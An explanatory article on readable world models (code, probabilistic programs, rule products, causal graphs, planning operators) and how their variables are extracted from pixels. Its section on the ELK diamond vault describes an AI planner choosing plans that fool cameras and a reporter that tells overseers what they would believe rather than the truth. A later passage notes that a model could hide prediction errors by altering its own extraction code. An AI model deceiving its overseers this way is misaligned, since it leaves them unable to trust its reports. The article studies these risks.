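# World models written as programs, probabilistic programs or equations: building them, checking them and what their readability costs

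## World models, programs and the reason to want readable ones

A world model predicts what happens next in an environment, given the present situation and an action. Robots, game-playing systems and other AI agents use world models to predict the results of actions before taking them. The idea is much older than deep learning. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, trace the term to the psychologist Kenneth Craik in 1943, and find similar ideas in 1960s cognitive science and in control engineering.

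Most current world models are neural networks, and in robotics most of those predict video. What such a network has learned is stored in its weights, often billions of numbers, which nobody can read. A world model can also be written as code, a probabilistic program or equations, so that a person can read it to see what it predicts and why. Whether this is worth doing depends on how well these models predict, how much work they take to build, and how much of what an AI system relies on is actually in the readable text.

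Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. Hou and colleagues complain that it now covers video predictors and even any predictive structure inside a large policy (the component that chooses actions). In the narrower, standard sense, a world model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) defines the term by function and leaves the architecture open, but requires the model to be at least partly learned. That definition excludes a simulator that an engineer writes entirely by hand but includes a program that a search procedure finds from data. The distinction matters little for the question of readability.

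### A box on a grid

Take a grid of five columns and five rows, numbered from 0 to 4, with one box on it. A push slides the box one cell, unless a wall is in the way. Someone who watches for a while might write down this:

| Box before | Push | Box after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | right | (2, 2) |
| (2, 2) | right | (3, 2) |
| (3, 2) | up | (3, 3) |
| (4, 1) | right | (4, 1) |

The table is already a world model, if a poor one. It has no row for a box at (0, 0). A complete table needs 100 rows, 25 cells times 4 pushes, and the first 99 do nothing to settle the last. The same behaviour fits into five lines of Python:

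```python
MOVES = {"left": (-1, 0), "right": (1, 0), "up": (0, 1), "down": (0, -1)}
def step(box, push):
    dx, dy = MOVES[push]
    x, y = box[0] + dx, box[1] + dy
    return (x, y) if 0 <= x < 5 and 0 <= y < 5 else box
```

The function `step` is a transition function, the part of a world model that maps a state and an action to the next state. The first line defines how each push changes the position, and the last line handles the wall. A world model written as an executable program in an ordinary programming language is called a code world model. This one covers all hundred cases, including those nobody observed. Adapting it to a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells requires changing only two numbers, whereas the table would grow to four million rows.

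The program is also a guess, because four observations do not prove that the left-hand wall behaves like the right-hand one. If the guess is wrong, the program gives a wrong answer without warning, whereas a table with that row missing would give no answer.

To act on predictions, a system also needs a planner, a search procedure that tries action sequences in a world model and picks one. Suppose the box is at (1, 2) and should end up at (3, 3). A planner can run `step` on all 64 possible sequences of three pushes and find the three that work, which are two pushes right and one up in any order. The real box doesn't move during the search, so any mistake in `step` carries over into the plan.

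### When the push can fail

Now let the push fail one time in ten. The program needs a random choice:

```python
def noisy_step(box, push):
    fails = sample(Bernoulli(0.1))
    return box if fails else step(box, push)
```

`Bernoulli(0.1)` returns true with probability 0.1. The prediction is now a distribution over outcomes. A push right from (1, 2) leads to (2, 2) with probability 0.9 and leaves the box in place with probability 0.1. The three-push plan succeeds with probability 0.9³, or about 73%.

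A probabilistic program needs conditioning as well as random numbers, according to Van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018) in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*. An ordinary language with a random-number generator gives a simulator that runs forwards. A probabilistic programming language also lets the programmer state an observation, then works out which random choices could have led to it. *Probabilistic Programs of Thought* (2026) gives the same two ingredients, random variables and an `observe` statement.

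Suppose the box starts in column 1, is pushed right three times, and ends up in column 3. Exactly one push must have failed. The probability of this outcome was 3 × 0.1 × 0.9², or about 24%, and each push has a one-third probability of being the one that failed. If a box away from the wall doesn't move after a push, the push certainly failed. But a box in column 4 is against the wall and stays there whether or not a push to the right works, so seeing it stay leaves the probability of failure at 0.1. This difference follows from the last line of `step` and needs no extra code.

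Conditioning can also estimate the failure rate. Van de Meent and colleagues work through the textbook case of a coin with unknown bias *x*. If the prior on *x* is a Beta(α, β) distribution and a flip gives *y* (1 or 0), the updated belief is Beta(α + *y*, β − *y* + 1). The same rule applies to pushes if a failure counts as 1. Starting from Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates as equally likely, ten pushes away from the walls with one failure give Beta(2, 10), which has a mean of one sixth. With more pushes, the mean would move towards the true rate.

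Conditioning doesn't usually give a formula this simple. In general, it requires summing over every combination of random choices the program might have made. The number of combinations doubles with each push, so three pushes give eight and fifty give about a quadrillion. Practical systems therefore approximate the sum, mostly by sampling.

### The same box in a network

A neural world model, which stores its knowledge in the weights of a neural network, can also learn the box. With 29 inputs (one for each cell and one for each push), a middle layer of 64 units and 25 outputs, it has 3,545 adjustable numbers. After training, it may well predict all hundred cases correctly. But no single number represents the wall, so a person who wants to know what happens at the left-hand edge has to run the network to find out.

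A network can still contain something recognisable. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, partly reverse-engineered a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. They found channels in its internal state that store future moves. A high value at some location means that a box there will go in that channel's direction. The connections between these channels encode the change of position that each action produces, which is more or less the `MOVES` line above. It took a research project to recover this, and the result was only part of a transition model.

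The practical difference is clearest when a model needs repair. If the real box sticks at (2, 2) because someone spilled glue there, a programmer can fix the program by adding one line. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) presents this as the main advantage of programs. When a predicted sequence goes wrong, people can examine and revise the transition law itself, whereas a neural predictor would need retraining. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey models in which a language model writes code that then makes the predictions. They add exact reproducibility and formal verification to the advantages, but note that somebody has to construct a new program for each environment, and that the environment has to be one that code can specify. Game rules and software interfaces meet this condition, but Li and colleagues think everyday common sense requires a neural model.

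The term "code world model" has several meanings. Here it means code that represents the world model, as it does in the textbook-style overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024). Meta's language model called Code World Model, described in *CWM* (2025), is unrelated. It is a neural network with 32 billion parameters, and its training data included execution traces of over 120 million Python functions, from which it learned to predict the values of a program's variables after each line. It is therefore a neural world model of a Python interpreter. Chen, Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Code World Model*, use the name for a hybrid in which a coding agent keeps the state of a game world in code and a neural video model draws the pictures.

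### The diamond and the camera

An engineer might like programs simply because they are easy to repair. Safety researchers have another reason, which goes back to *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in December 2021. The report describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and actuators. The system consists of a world model and a planner. The world model is a neural network that takes the camera's view and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the planner searches for actions that lead to such videos.

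Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One may let a thief replace the diamond with a convincing fake, and another may tamper with the camera. The predicted video looks fine, so the planner picks the plan. But the network could predict the video correctly only because something in its computation tracked the trick. In that limited sense, the network "knows" that the diamond is gone. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report facts that its predictions depend on but its visible output leaves out. More cameras would help for a time, but Christiano and colleagues want to avoid a race between people installing sensors and their own AI system finding ways around them.

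The natural fix is to train a second output, a reporter, that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can supply correct answers for simple scenes, in the hope that the reporter will also answer truthfully on hard ones. But two very different reporters would pass this training. A "direct translator" looks up the diamond in the network's internal state and puts the result into human terms. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video. In simple scenes people believe the truth, so both reporters give the same answers and training doesn't favour the direct translator. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, training even favours the simulator, because it reproduces the mistakes. The two reporters give different answers only in the cases that matter, where the deception is good enough to fool people.

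ARC names translating between an AI's model of the world and a human's as the core difficulty. An ontology mismatch occurs when a model divides the world into different things than people do. A mild mismatch is harmless. For example, a person may think of the diamond as being in the vault, in the robber's bag or out of the country, while the network stores what is at each point in space. A short loop over the points translates one into the other. But a network might also forecast society from regularities that don't involve what any individual believes or wants. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messy mismatch, where the network's internal quantities correspond to no concept that people would recognise.

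How likely this is remains an open question. In the report, Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as anyone can describe one coherent scenario in which it fails, and they grant that networks may mostly use human concepts. Their argument is good evidence that honest reporting isn't automatic, but it provides little evidence about how often a real network would need a translator that nobody can write.

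A readable world model seems to avoid these problems. The grid program stores the box's position in `box`, so nobody has to train a reporter to find it. If the vault's world model were a program with a variable `diamond_location`, the vault's operators could run the plan through the program and read off the value.

Christiano and colleagues considered something close to this, in which people adopt a better model of the world than their own, and saw two obstacles. The first is that ordinary training may need less computation to find predictive knowledge than any process that produces models people understand. In protein folding, their example, a network that predicts shapes may need far less computation than one that can explain them. The second is that the most predictive model may lack familiar variables like "diamond", or may keep them with changed meanings. Christiano and colleagues consider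 changed meanings just as bad, and worse if nobody notices. In a program, this would be a variable still called `diamond_location` that actually tracks where the camera shows a diamond.

### What "legible" can mean

Legibility is how well a person can tell, by reading a model, what it predicts and why. People who call a world model legible may mean any of three properties, and a model can have one without the others.

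One is that a person can read the program line by line and work out by hand what it will return. A person can easily do this for the five lines above, but might not be able to for a hundred thousand equally simple lines.

Another is that the variables match human concepts. If we number the cells of the grid from 0 to 24, row by row, the rule for a push to the right becomes "add 1, unless the number leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5". The predictions are exactly the same and the arithmetic is easy, but the rule no longer mentions a box or a wall. Christiano and colleagues give a starker example from the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die. Its complete physics is three rules: a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, a dead cell comes alive if it has exactly three, and every other cell is dead in the next round. Suppose the grid has inhabitants who see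 only the total number of live cells in blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, and who think in terms of objects that drift, flicker or sit still. They cannot work out from the three rules alone where any of their objects are. They also need a dictionary from objects to cell patterns, and its length grows with the size of the patterns. For large objects, the dictionary can become more complicated than a full account of how the inhabitants themselves reason. Readable code therefore does not remove ontology mismatch. Conversely, if a single unit in a network happened to stand for the diamond, people could look it up there without being able to read anything else in the network.

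The last property is completeness, meaning that the text contains everything the system relies on. In the hybrid of Chen and colleagues, the code determines where things are and which consequences persist, but the video model fills in local motion and physical interactions from what it learned in training, so part of the physics is not in the code. Even the box program depends on outside input, because `step` needs a starting position, which in a real room would have to come from a camera and a perception front end (the component that turns pixels into variables). The vault program has the same weakness. It could be short, with a `diamond_location` that means exactly what people take it to mean, and still put the diamond on its pedestal after the theft because the network that reads the camera classified a fake as the real one.

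## Choosing the form of the program

The box on its grid is easy to model because the whole state is visible, a push nearly always has the same effect, and five lines of code cover the rules. When a world is random, partly hidden or large, the form of the program limits what the model can express. Li and colleagues find that language models write many kinds of code as world models, from state machines (lists of situations and the moves between them) and planning operators to complete simulators. Five forms show the main trade-offs.

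| Form | Random world | Partly hidden world | Large world |
|---|---|---|---|
| One deterministic program | Poor | Good if past events settle the hidden values | Hard to write and repair |
| Many small rules, multiplied together | Good, one feature at a time | Rules can look back over past events | Good, since rules come and go singly |
| Probabilistic program with hidden state | Good | Best, since it tracks several possibilities | Tracking them becomes expensive |
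| Planning operators | Poor in the usual form | Poor in the usual form | Good for long plans |
| Code joined to a causal graph | Good, even when random variables move together | Limited to the variables in the graph | Searching for the graph becomes expensive |

### One deterministic program

A single function that returns exactly one next state, like `step`, keeps errors from building up. A model that gets each step right with probability 0.95 gets a whole sequence of twenty right only about 36% of the time, whereas a correct program gets every sequence right. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three small simulated worlds, one of them a software team's backlog. Programs written by a language model reproduced all 24 test sequences of twenty steps exactly, while a language model that predicted each next state directly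 completed none. The test favoured code, because the three worlds were themselves short programs with rules that people could state in words. A program with a wrong rule also makes the same mistake every time that rule applies.

A deterministic program can also handle some hidden information. *Tycho* (2026) describes a system for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules the player must discover. Its world model is a Python program with four functions, which set up the starting state, advance it, draw it as a grid and report whether the level is over. The state can include things the screen doesn't show, such as a counter or the selected tool, and the program updates them after each action. This works when past events determine the hidden value, but not when the value can't be worked out from them, as with a coin under a cup.

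Randomness is harder to handle. Schwoebel and colleagues pass a random seed through the program, which makes a random run repeatable but doesn't by itself give the probability of what was observed. In a game with no randomness, if the same action has different effects in what looks like the same situation, the description of the state must lack some distinction. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026), which also addresses ARC-AGI-3, records what each action does to each type of object and searches for the missing distinction when the effects differ. In a random world, such a search could invent distinctions that don't exist.

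### Many small rules: PoE-World

A single long function for a large world has to get everything right at once, and a language model that repairs one part may damage another. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces that function with hundreds of short programs, called experts. Each expert covers one regularity in an Atari game. For example, one sets the player's horizontal speed to −1 if the player stands on a conveyor belt and presses nothing. The experts take lists of objects from an object detector as input, rather than pixels.

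A language model writes the experts as ordinary deterministic Python, which Piriyakulkij and colleagues found much more effective than asking for probabilistic programs. PoE-World then converts each expert's output into a probability distribution. Most of the probability goes to the value that the expert sets, and a little goes to every other value. Any feature that the expert doesn't set gets a uniform distribution. To predict the next observation, PoE-World multiplies the distributions, each raised to the power of a weight θ:

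p(next observation | history) ∝ p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × p₃^θ₃ × …

The sign ∝ means that the products still have to be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose an object's speed can be −2, 0 or 2. Expert A has weight 1 and favours −2, while expert B has weight 2 and favours 0.

| Speed | Expert A | Expert B | A × B² | After scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.064 | 0.88 |
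| 2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

With equal weights of 1, the speeds −2 and 0 would each have a probability of 0.47. A third expert that gave each speed a probability of one third would change nothing, because it would multiply all three rows by the same factor. A rule about skulls therefore doesn't affect a prediction about ladders if it gives every outcome the same probability. An expert that gave speed 0 a probability of exactly zero would exclude it whatever B predicted, so each expert gives a small probability to the values it doesn't predict.

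Scaling is easy for three speeds, but a game has many objects. Ten objects with two speeds each, and three possible values per speed, give about 3.5 billion possible next observations. PoE-World avoids summing over them by assuming that the features are independent given the history. It can then scale each feature separately, which in this example takes twenty sums of three terms.

Each expert can use as much of the history as it needs, for instance to compute how long the player has been falling. Piriyakulkij and colleagues prefer this to a shared hidden state, because adding a variable to that state could mean rewriting every expert that reads it.

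The independence assumption makes a model inaccurate when features are correlated. For example, a ball might go either up and left or down and right, with equal probability. A model with independent features gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, even though two of them never happen.

PoE-World fits the weights by maximizing the total log-probability of the observed transitions, with a penalty on large weights. It then deletes every expert with a weight below 0.01, which hardly changes the predictions because a weight near zero makes an expert's distribution almost uniform. The language model can therefore propose many wrong rules, as long as the data contradict them. When new observations arrive, PoE-World writes more experts and refits the weights.

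The resulting predictions can still be blurry. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, the model predicts a general downward movement instead of an exact landing, so PoE-World also learns hard constraints, such as a rule that the player's feet must line up with the top of a conveyor belt. The model gives zero probability to an outcome that satisfies none of these constraints. It doesn't require all of them, because the game's physics is odd. For example, a player climbing down a ladder can overlap a platform.

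### How well PoE-World plays

Piriyakulkij and colleagues gave PoE-World a demonstration of under 1,000 frames for each of two games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, then let it play for at most 3,000 more steps. They compared it with PPO, a standard learning algorithm that has no world model, and with WorldCoder, which has a language model write and repair a single program. They also made a variant of each game, with three balls and three opponents in Pong and extra skulls and ladders in Montezuma's Revenge, and provided no demonstration for either variant.

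| Method | Pong | Pong variant | Montezuma's Revenge | Montezuma variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.7 | −20.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| WorldCoder with PoE-World's planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| PoE-World with planner | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

The Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's in a game to 21, so PoE-World still loses clearly. It does better than PPO with little data, but PPO overtakes it after a little over a million steps and goes on to win easily. When PPO first trained inside PoE-World's model, it needed 200,000 real steps to beat random play, compared with a million without that training.

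PoE-World scored 100 on Montezuma's Revenge and PPO scored zero after 20 million steps, but this gap reflects differences in exploration more than in prediction. A player scores nothing until it collects a key, which takes at least 100 actions. PoE-World's planner starts with the key as its goal and measures the distance to it, whereas PPO has to find the key by chance. PoE-World also did not reach 100 reliably. Piriyakulkij and colleagues ran the planner three times on each of three initial world models, and only five of the nine attempts succeeded. Without the hard constraints, two of nine succeeded, although the accuracy of the next-step predictions barely changed.

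The comparison with WorldCoder is fairer because both methods used the same planner. WorldCoder's program for Montezuma's Revenge had fewer than 100 lines and let the player fly around the map. PoE-World's had more than 4,000 lines and captured how platforms and ladders restrict movement. On random test frames from the game, PoE-World predicted the whole next observation correctly 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

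But the 4,000 lines of PoE-World's model also take longer to read. Each expert is short and clear, but the model as a whole is much harder to read because no single expert contains the prediction. To find out what happens on a ladder, a reader has to collect every expert that sets the relevant speed, check the fitted weights and multiply their predictions.

### Rules with stated conditions: OneLife

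*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) keeps the weighted product but gives each rule an explicit condition. In its system, OneLife, each rule is called a law and has a precondition, which is true or false for a given state and action, and an effect, which is a distribution over a few features. Only laws whose precondition holds contribute to a prediction. If the player and a zombie both move, OneLife adjusts the weights of the two movement laws and does not change the weight of the inventory law.

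Khan and colleagues tested it on their own version of Crafter, a survival game with random creatures, resources and tools. Their version provides the complete state as structured text, often with more than a hundred entries. A language model explored the game for one episode without rewards. It started with only general information about survival games, such as that some creatures are hostile, and had to discover the exact rules. A language model then wrote a separate law for each change in the recorded states.

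In OneLife's main test, a world model had to pick the true next state from 7 to 11 candidates, where the others had been altered to break a rule of the game. OneLife ranked the true state higher than the baseline did in 16 of 23 scenarios. The baseline applied PoE-World's weight-fitting method to OneLife's laws and exploration data, so the two differed only in how the weights were fitted.

OneLife ranked the true state first in 18.7% of cases, compared with 10.8% for the baseline and 8.5% for random guessing. Leaving the weights unfitted gave 13.0%, so PoE-World's fitting lowered the score here. Khan and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant rules, whose uniform predictions they say make the result noisy. But an exactly uniform prediction cancels out of the product, as the third expert's did above, so this explanation is incomplete at best.

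A success rate below one in five is low, even if it is twice the rate of guessing. The model was still good enough for some coarse decisions. Khan and colleagues wrote two plans for each of three tasks. In one task, the choice was between making a sword before fighting zombies and attacking at once. Simulations in OneLife's model ranked the better plan higher in all three tasks, though choosing at random would get all three right one time in eight.

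Another choice is how far to split the program up. Courtis and colleagues tested this on one ARC-AGI-3 game, using the same sequence of actions for several code layouts. One layout put all the rules into a single function, another gave every type of object its own class, and a third gave a type its own rules only where the recorded effects made this easy. They then changed a mechanic, added new objects or altered a global rule, and measured how well the programs predicted unseen transitions and how much code needed rewriting. Programs with the third layout generalised better and were easier to repair than those with the single function or the strict classes. One game is thin evidence, but the result is plausible because a rule about keys belongs with the other code for keys, while a rule that affects everything on the screen is easier to find and change in one place.

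### Random variables that move together: CASSANDRA

PoE-World and OneLife both predict each feature independently, given the past. This describes a shop poorly, because the number of customers and the day's profit are both uncertain, but a day with few customers rarely brings a high profit. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) uses code for the deterministic part of a business and a causal graph for the random part.

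The code consists of separate functions that cover things like the price of a new oven, fixed salaries and whether an action is allowed. Each repair adds, removes or replaces one function. In a theme-park simulator, the repaired code was 94.5% accurate at predicting whether an action would be allowed, compared with 90.5% for a version of WorldCoder that repaired one large program.

In the graph, an arrow from customer satisfaction to customer numbers means that the model draws satisfaction first, then customer numbers given that value. The joint probability is the product of these conditional probabilities, so related variables stay consistent. A language model proposes the first graphs from a written description of the business, and a search procedure then changes the arrows. The search favours graphs that fit the data, have fewer arrows, and get a high rating from the language model for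 consistency with the description.

The graph uses neural networks instead of code for the conditional distributions at its nodes, so a person can read which variables influence which, but not by how much.

Lymperopoulos and colleagues first tried the graphs in a simulated coffee shop over 50 days, using the true simulator for the deterministic effects. A planner with the full CASSANDRA graph finished with an average budget of 9,951. Predicting each random variable independently gave 4,853, with some bankruptcies. A search that began from a random graph, without the language model's help, gave 1,670, so a graph with bad arrows did worse than one with none. All these models had about the same error when predicting individual variables, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the difference that mattered for planning.

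In the theme park, about 95% of runs with CASSANDRA avoided bankruptcy for 50 days, compared with 29% for independent predictions. But CASSANDRA had considerable help from a search agent with access to the true simulator, which produced the 84 training runs, and from people, who decided in advance which variables were random. The graph modelled only six of these variables to keep the search manageable.

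### Hidden state

Some facts are hidden and can't be worked out from past events. In the tiger problem, a standard example, there is a tiger behind one of two doors and a treasure behind the other. The player can open a door or listen first, and listening indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, describe such worlds with four short probabilistic programs, for the starting state, the transitions, the observations and the rewards. In the notation used for the box, the observation program is roughly this:

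```python
def hear(tiger_side, action):
    if action != "listen":
        return None
    correct = sample(Bernoulli(0.85))
    return tiger_side if correct else opposite(tiger_side)
```

Each door starts with a probability of 0.5. One sound from the left raises the probability of the left door to 0.85, and a second raises it to 0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²), or about 0.97. If the second sound comes from the right instead, the probability returns to 0.5. A planner can use these numbers to decide whether to listen again. In larger worlds, Curtis and colleagues' system keeps a sample of possible states and updates it after each observation. They acknowledge that this scales badly to very large state spaces.

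The system starts learning the programs from ten human demonstrations. It also receives the hidden states after each episode ends, which are easy to obtain in a simulator but can be hard to obtain for a robot. A language model writes candidate programs and repairs those that fail. A candidate's score is its coverage, the share of observed outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero.

Coverage is a crude measure. The tiger program would get full marks with 0.6 or 0.99 in place of 0.85, because both sounds would still be possible. A program that allowed every outcome would also get full marks. Curtis and colleagues tried comparing whole distributions, but this led to more overfitting. They accept that coverage sometimes produces overly vague models, which make behaviour less efficient.

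The method matched or beat all the learned and language-model baselines on seven simulated problems, mostly small grid worlds. Its transition programs covered all the test data on every problem, but starting states were much harder to model. In a door-unlocking game, the starting-state program covered 88% of the training data but only 24% of the test data. On a real robot that had to find an apple, the system learned that the apple was always on a certain type of furniture, and it searched more efficiently than a model that assumed the apple could be anywhere.

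### Planning operators

All the models so far predict one small step at a time, and a planner has to search through long sequences of such steps. A planning operator skips the details. It states when an abstract action is possible and what will be true afterwards. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning*, use this one for Sokoban:

```
push_to_hole(box)
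    precondition: this box is not yet in a hole
    effect:       this box is in a hole, and no box is stuck
```

TheoryCoder's high-level planner puts operators in order. The operators don't specify which way to walk, so a second planner searches for the moves that achieve each one, using an ordinary Python transition function that a language model has written from observations. A checking function connects the two levels by testing whether a detailed state satisfies an operator's effects. The condition about stuck boxes is essential, because without it the planner might put one box into a hole while trapping another in a corner.

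Operators greatly reduce search on hard levels. On one Sokoban level, planning took 0.4 seconds with operators and 150 seconds without them. On another, it took 25 seconds with operators, while the search without them reached the 500-second limit. On the easiest level, planning took less than a tenth of a second either way.

The games were all deterministic, and people wrote the operators by hand. This form is less suited to worlds with random events. Khan and colleagues considered the standard planning language for Crafter but chose Python, partly because the descriptions of the game's state became too long. They found the probabilistic version of the planning language harder for language models to write.

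A second version of TheoryCoder removes most of the manual work. In *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026) have a language model write the operators after seeing a few unrelated examples. The system then reuses these operators in later games. Over 13 tasks, it used about 122,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), compared with 438,000 for WorldCoder. It used 268,000 when it had to start afresh on every task, so reuse accounted for much of the saving.

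The code that tests whether an abstract condition holds in a detailed state was the weak point. When the game's description listed doors under the separate names "open_door" and "closed_door", the language model wrote faulty tests, such as ones that would work only if an opened door disappeared from the list. When the description instead defined a door as one object with properties for closed and locked, the tests were consistently correct.

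## Turning raw observations into the program's variables

The box program starts from a position such as (1, 2), and PoE-World's experts start from a list of objects, but a camera or game screen provides only pixels. An Atari frame has 33,600 coloured pixels, and nothing in them marks where the player ends and the ladder begins. The perception front end has to turn the pixels into variables before any rule can apply, so its mistakes carry over into every prediction.

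A front end can read the simulator's internal state, use a hand-written detector, use a neural network trained to find objects, query a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images), or run extraction code that the agent writes as it learns.

### Simulator state and hand-made detectors

The easiest option is to take the variables directly from a simulator, which already stores where everything is, and researchers often do this. *VisualPatchWorld*, which learns Python programs for four simulated control tasks, takes all its training data from the simulator. Its planner can get the current state from images, but mean success then falls from 69% to 61%. Simulator state contains no perception errors, so good results with it are no evidence that the method would work with a camera.

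Even a simulator's own memory can be hard to interpret. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) describes a toolkit that turns Atari games into lists of objects, each with a category, position, size and colour. One of its two methods reads the console's 128 bytes of memory. To find out what each byte means, Delfosse and colleagues let agents play, tracked the objects on the screen and looked for bytes that changed with them. They also changed bytes and watched how the picture changed. Bytes often don't hold plain coordinates. Kangaroo, for example, stores the player's height as a category.

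The other method detects objects in the screen image. Atari games draw most objects in a few fixed colours, so a detector can look for an object's colour in the region where that object can appear. In Pong, the opponent's paddle and the scores are the same orange, but only the paddle appears between the white lines. A person can read such a detector in full and see when it will fail.

The screen method misses a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man whenever the ghost blinks off, and it misses objects that are behind others. The memory method keeps track of these, but it also lists objects that the game has stopped drawing, for instance while the picture is frozen after the player dies. Comparing the two lists reveals such errors, but not mistakes that both methods share or objects left out deliberately. For example, OCAtari counts the maze in Ms. Pac-Man as background, so a program that receives only the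 object list has no walls to refer to in its rules.

Unreliable object detection, rather than the method for writing rules, limited PoE-World's tests to two games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. OCAtari covered more than 40 games, but Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to patch its detection by hand for each game they used, which they considered infeasible for the full set of Atari games.

### Learned encoders and vision-language models

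An object-centric encoder is a neural network that learns to divide an image into objects, usually without labels. A reliable one would remove the need for hand-made detectors. Delfosse and colleagues compared two such encoders, SPACE and SPOC, with their own memory method. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of reported objects that are real with the share of real objects that are reported.

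| Game | SPACE | SPOC | OCAtari, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.4% | 90.5% | 87.4% |
| Pong | 10.7% | 87.4% | 94.3% |
| Tennis | 3.6% | 40.2% | 99.3% |
| Space Invaders | 87.5% | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Average of seven games | 31.5% | 77.3% | 93.9% |

These encoders are several years old, and newer ones may do better. They had difficulty because the ball in Pong is only a few pixels, so an encoder can leave it out and still describe nearly all of the picture correctly. But without the ball, the program's variables no longer include what makes the score change.

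Vision-language models usually name the objects correctly but put them in the wrong place. *VisualPatchWorld* tested one with 397 billion parameters on PushT, a task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block. The model's coordinates were off by 236 pixels on average, compared with 1.8 pixels for a hand-made tool that finds each object by colour and takes the centre of the coloured area. In one frame the disc was at about (48, 308), and the model reported (42, 156), which looks plausible unless one knows the true position. The hand-made tool's failures are more obvious. On a simulated robot arm, it could find the fingertip but not the angles of the joints, because the whole arm was one blob of colour.

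*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) reports that vision-language models scored near chance on counting, relative depth and spatial relations in two benchmarks, BLINK and Eyes Wide Shut. Both date from 2024, so current models are probably better. The models also listed objects typical of a scene but absent from the image. One remedy is to have the model write code that redraws the image, then run it. The drawing makes missing objects and wrong counts visible, which an answer in words does not.

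### Extraction code that the agent writes

In the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3, nobody tells the player which coloured cells belong together, so an engineer can't write an object detector in advance. OPINE-World has a language model write the extraction function in Python, along with the rules. The function takes the previous state and the new frame, and returns a record of each object's identity, type, position, colour, rotation and visibility. Because the previous state is an input, the function can keep an object's record while something else covers the object. The system matches records between frames, first by name and position and then by name alone, to distinguish objects that moved from those that disappeared.

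When a prediction fails, the language model can revise the rules, the extraction function or both. It could therefore hide errors by writing an extraction function that drops every object the rules get wrong. To prevent this, OPINE-World compares the predicted and observed colour of each cell when it learns from frames. A program may exclude a timer display from the comparison, but only if the display is a straight strip at most two cells wide.

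Some ideas about objects are too vague for code, such as the idea that a certain colour may affect how a certain object behaves. OPINE-World keeps these in notes written in ordinary language. The notes also record rejected explanations and open questions, so that the language model doesn't have to work them out again. Courtis and colleagues tested one game five times with the notes and five times without. Clearing three levels took an average of 217 actions with the notes and 438 without, although two very long runs account for much of the difference.

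The remaining part is a table of counts, which Courtis and colleagues call a Bayesian belief state. For each combination of object type, action and surroundings, it records how often each effect occurred. In their example, a player tried to move right ten times, but moved only six times and stayed put the other four. Because the games are deterministic, this mixed result means that the description of the state treats different situations as the same.

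OPINE-World measures how mixed the outcomes are with entropy. To avoid overconfidence with few observations, it adds one imaginary observation of each effect. If only two effects are possible, the estimated probabilities are 7/12 for moving and 5/12 for staying. The entropy is 0.98, on a scale from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for a coin flip. Now suppose the language model proposes a variable `blocked_right`, which is true if there is a wall to the player's right. It splits the ten attempts like this:

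| Group | Moved | Stayed | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All attempts | 6 | 4 | 0.98 |
| No wall to the right | 6 | 0 | 0.54 |
| Wall to the right | 0 | 4 | 0.65 |

The average entropy of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.59. It is above zero only because the groups are small, with six and four observations. OPINE-World accepts a split that lowers the entropy by at least 0.05 and leaves at least one group with three or more observations that nearly all agree. `blocked_right` easily meets both conditions.

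The agent also uses the counts to choose what to try next. Each group gets an uncertainty of 1 − m/(n + 1), where m is the count of its most common outcome and n is its number of observations. This is 0.14 for the group without a wall and 0.20 for the group with one, but would be 0.45 if all ten attempts were in one group. The agent can therefore stop testing the player's movement and test something it has rarely tried.

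Mixed counts can also arise because the extraction function misread the frame, the matching step confused two objects, or one type includes both movable blocks and fixed walls. Courtis and colleagues acknowledge that the entropy doesn't identify the cause. The counts also record which properties changed but not by how much, so catching a rule that moves the player two cells instead of one requires checking predictions against past frames. Clean counts prove little if the agent has never tried the case that would reveal a missing variable. Until the player walks into a wall, for example, the counts give no reason to introduce `blocked_right`.

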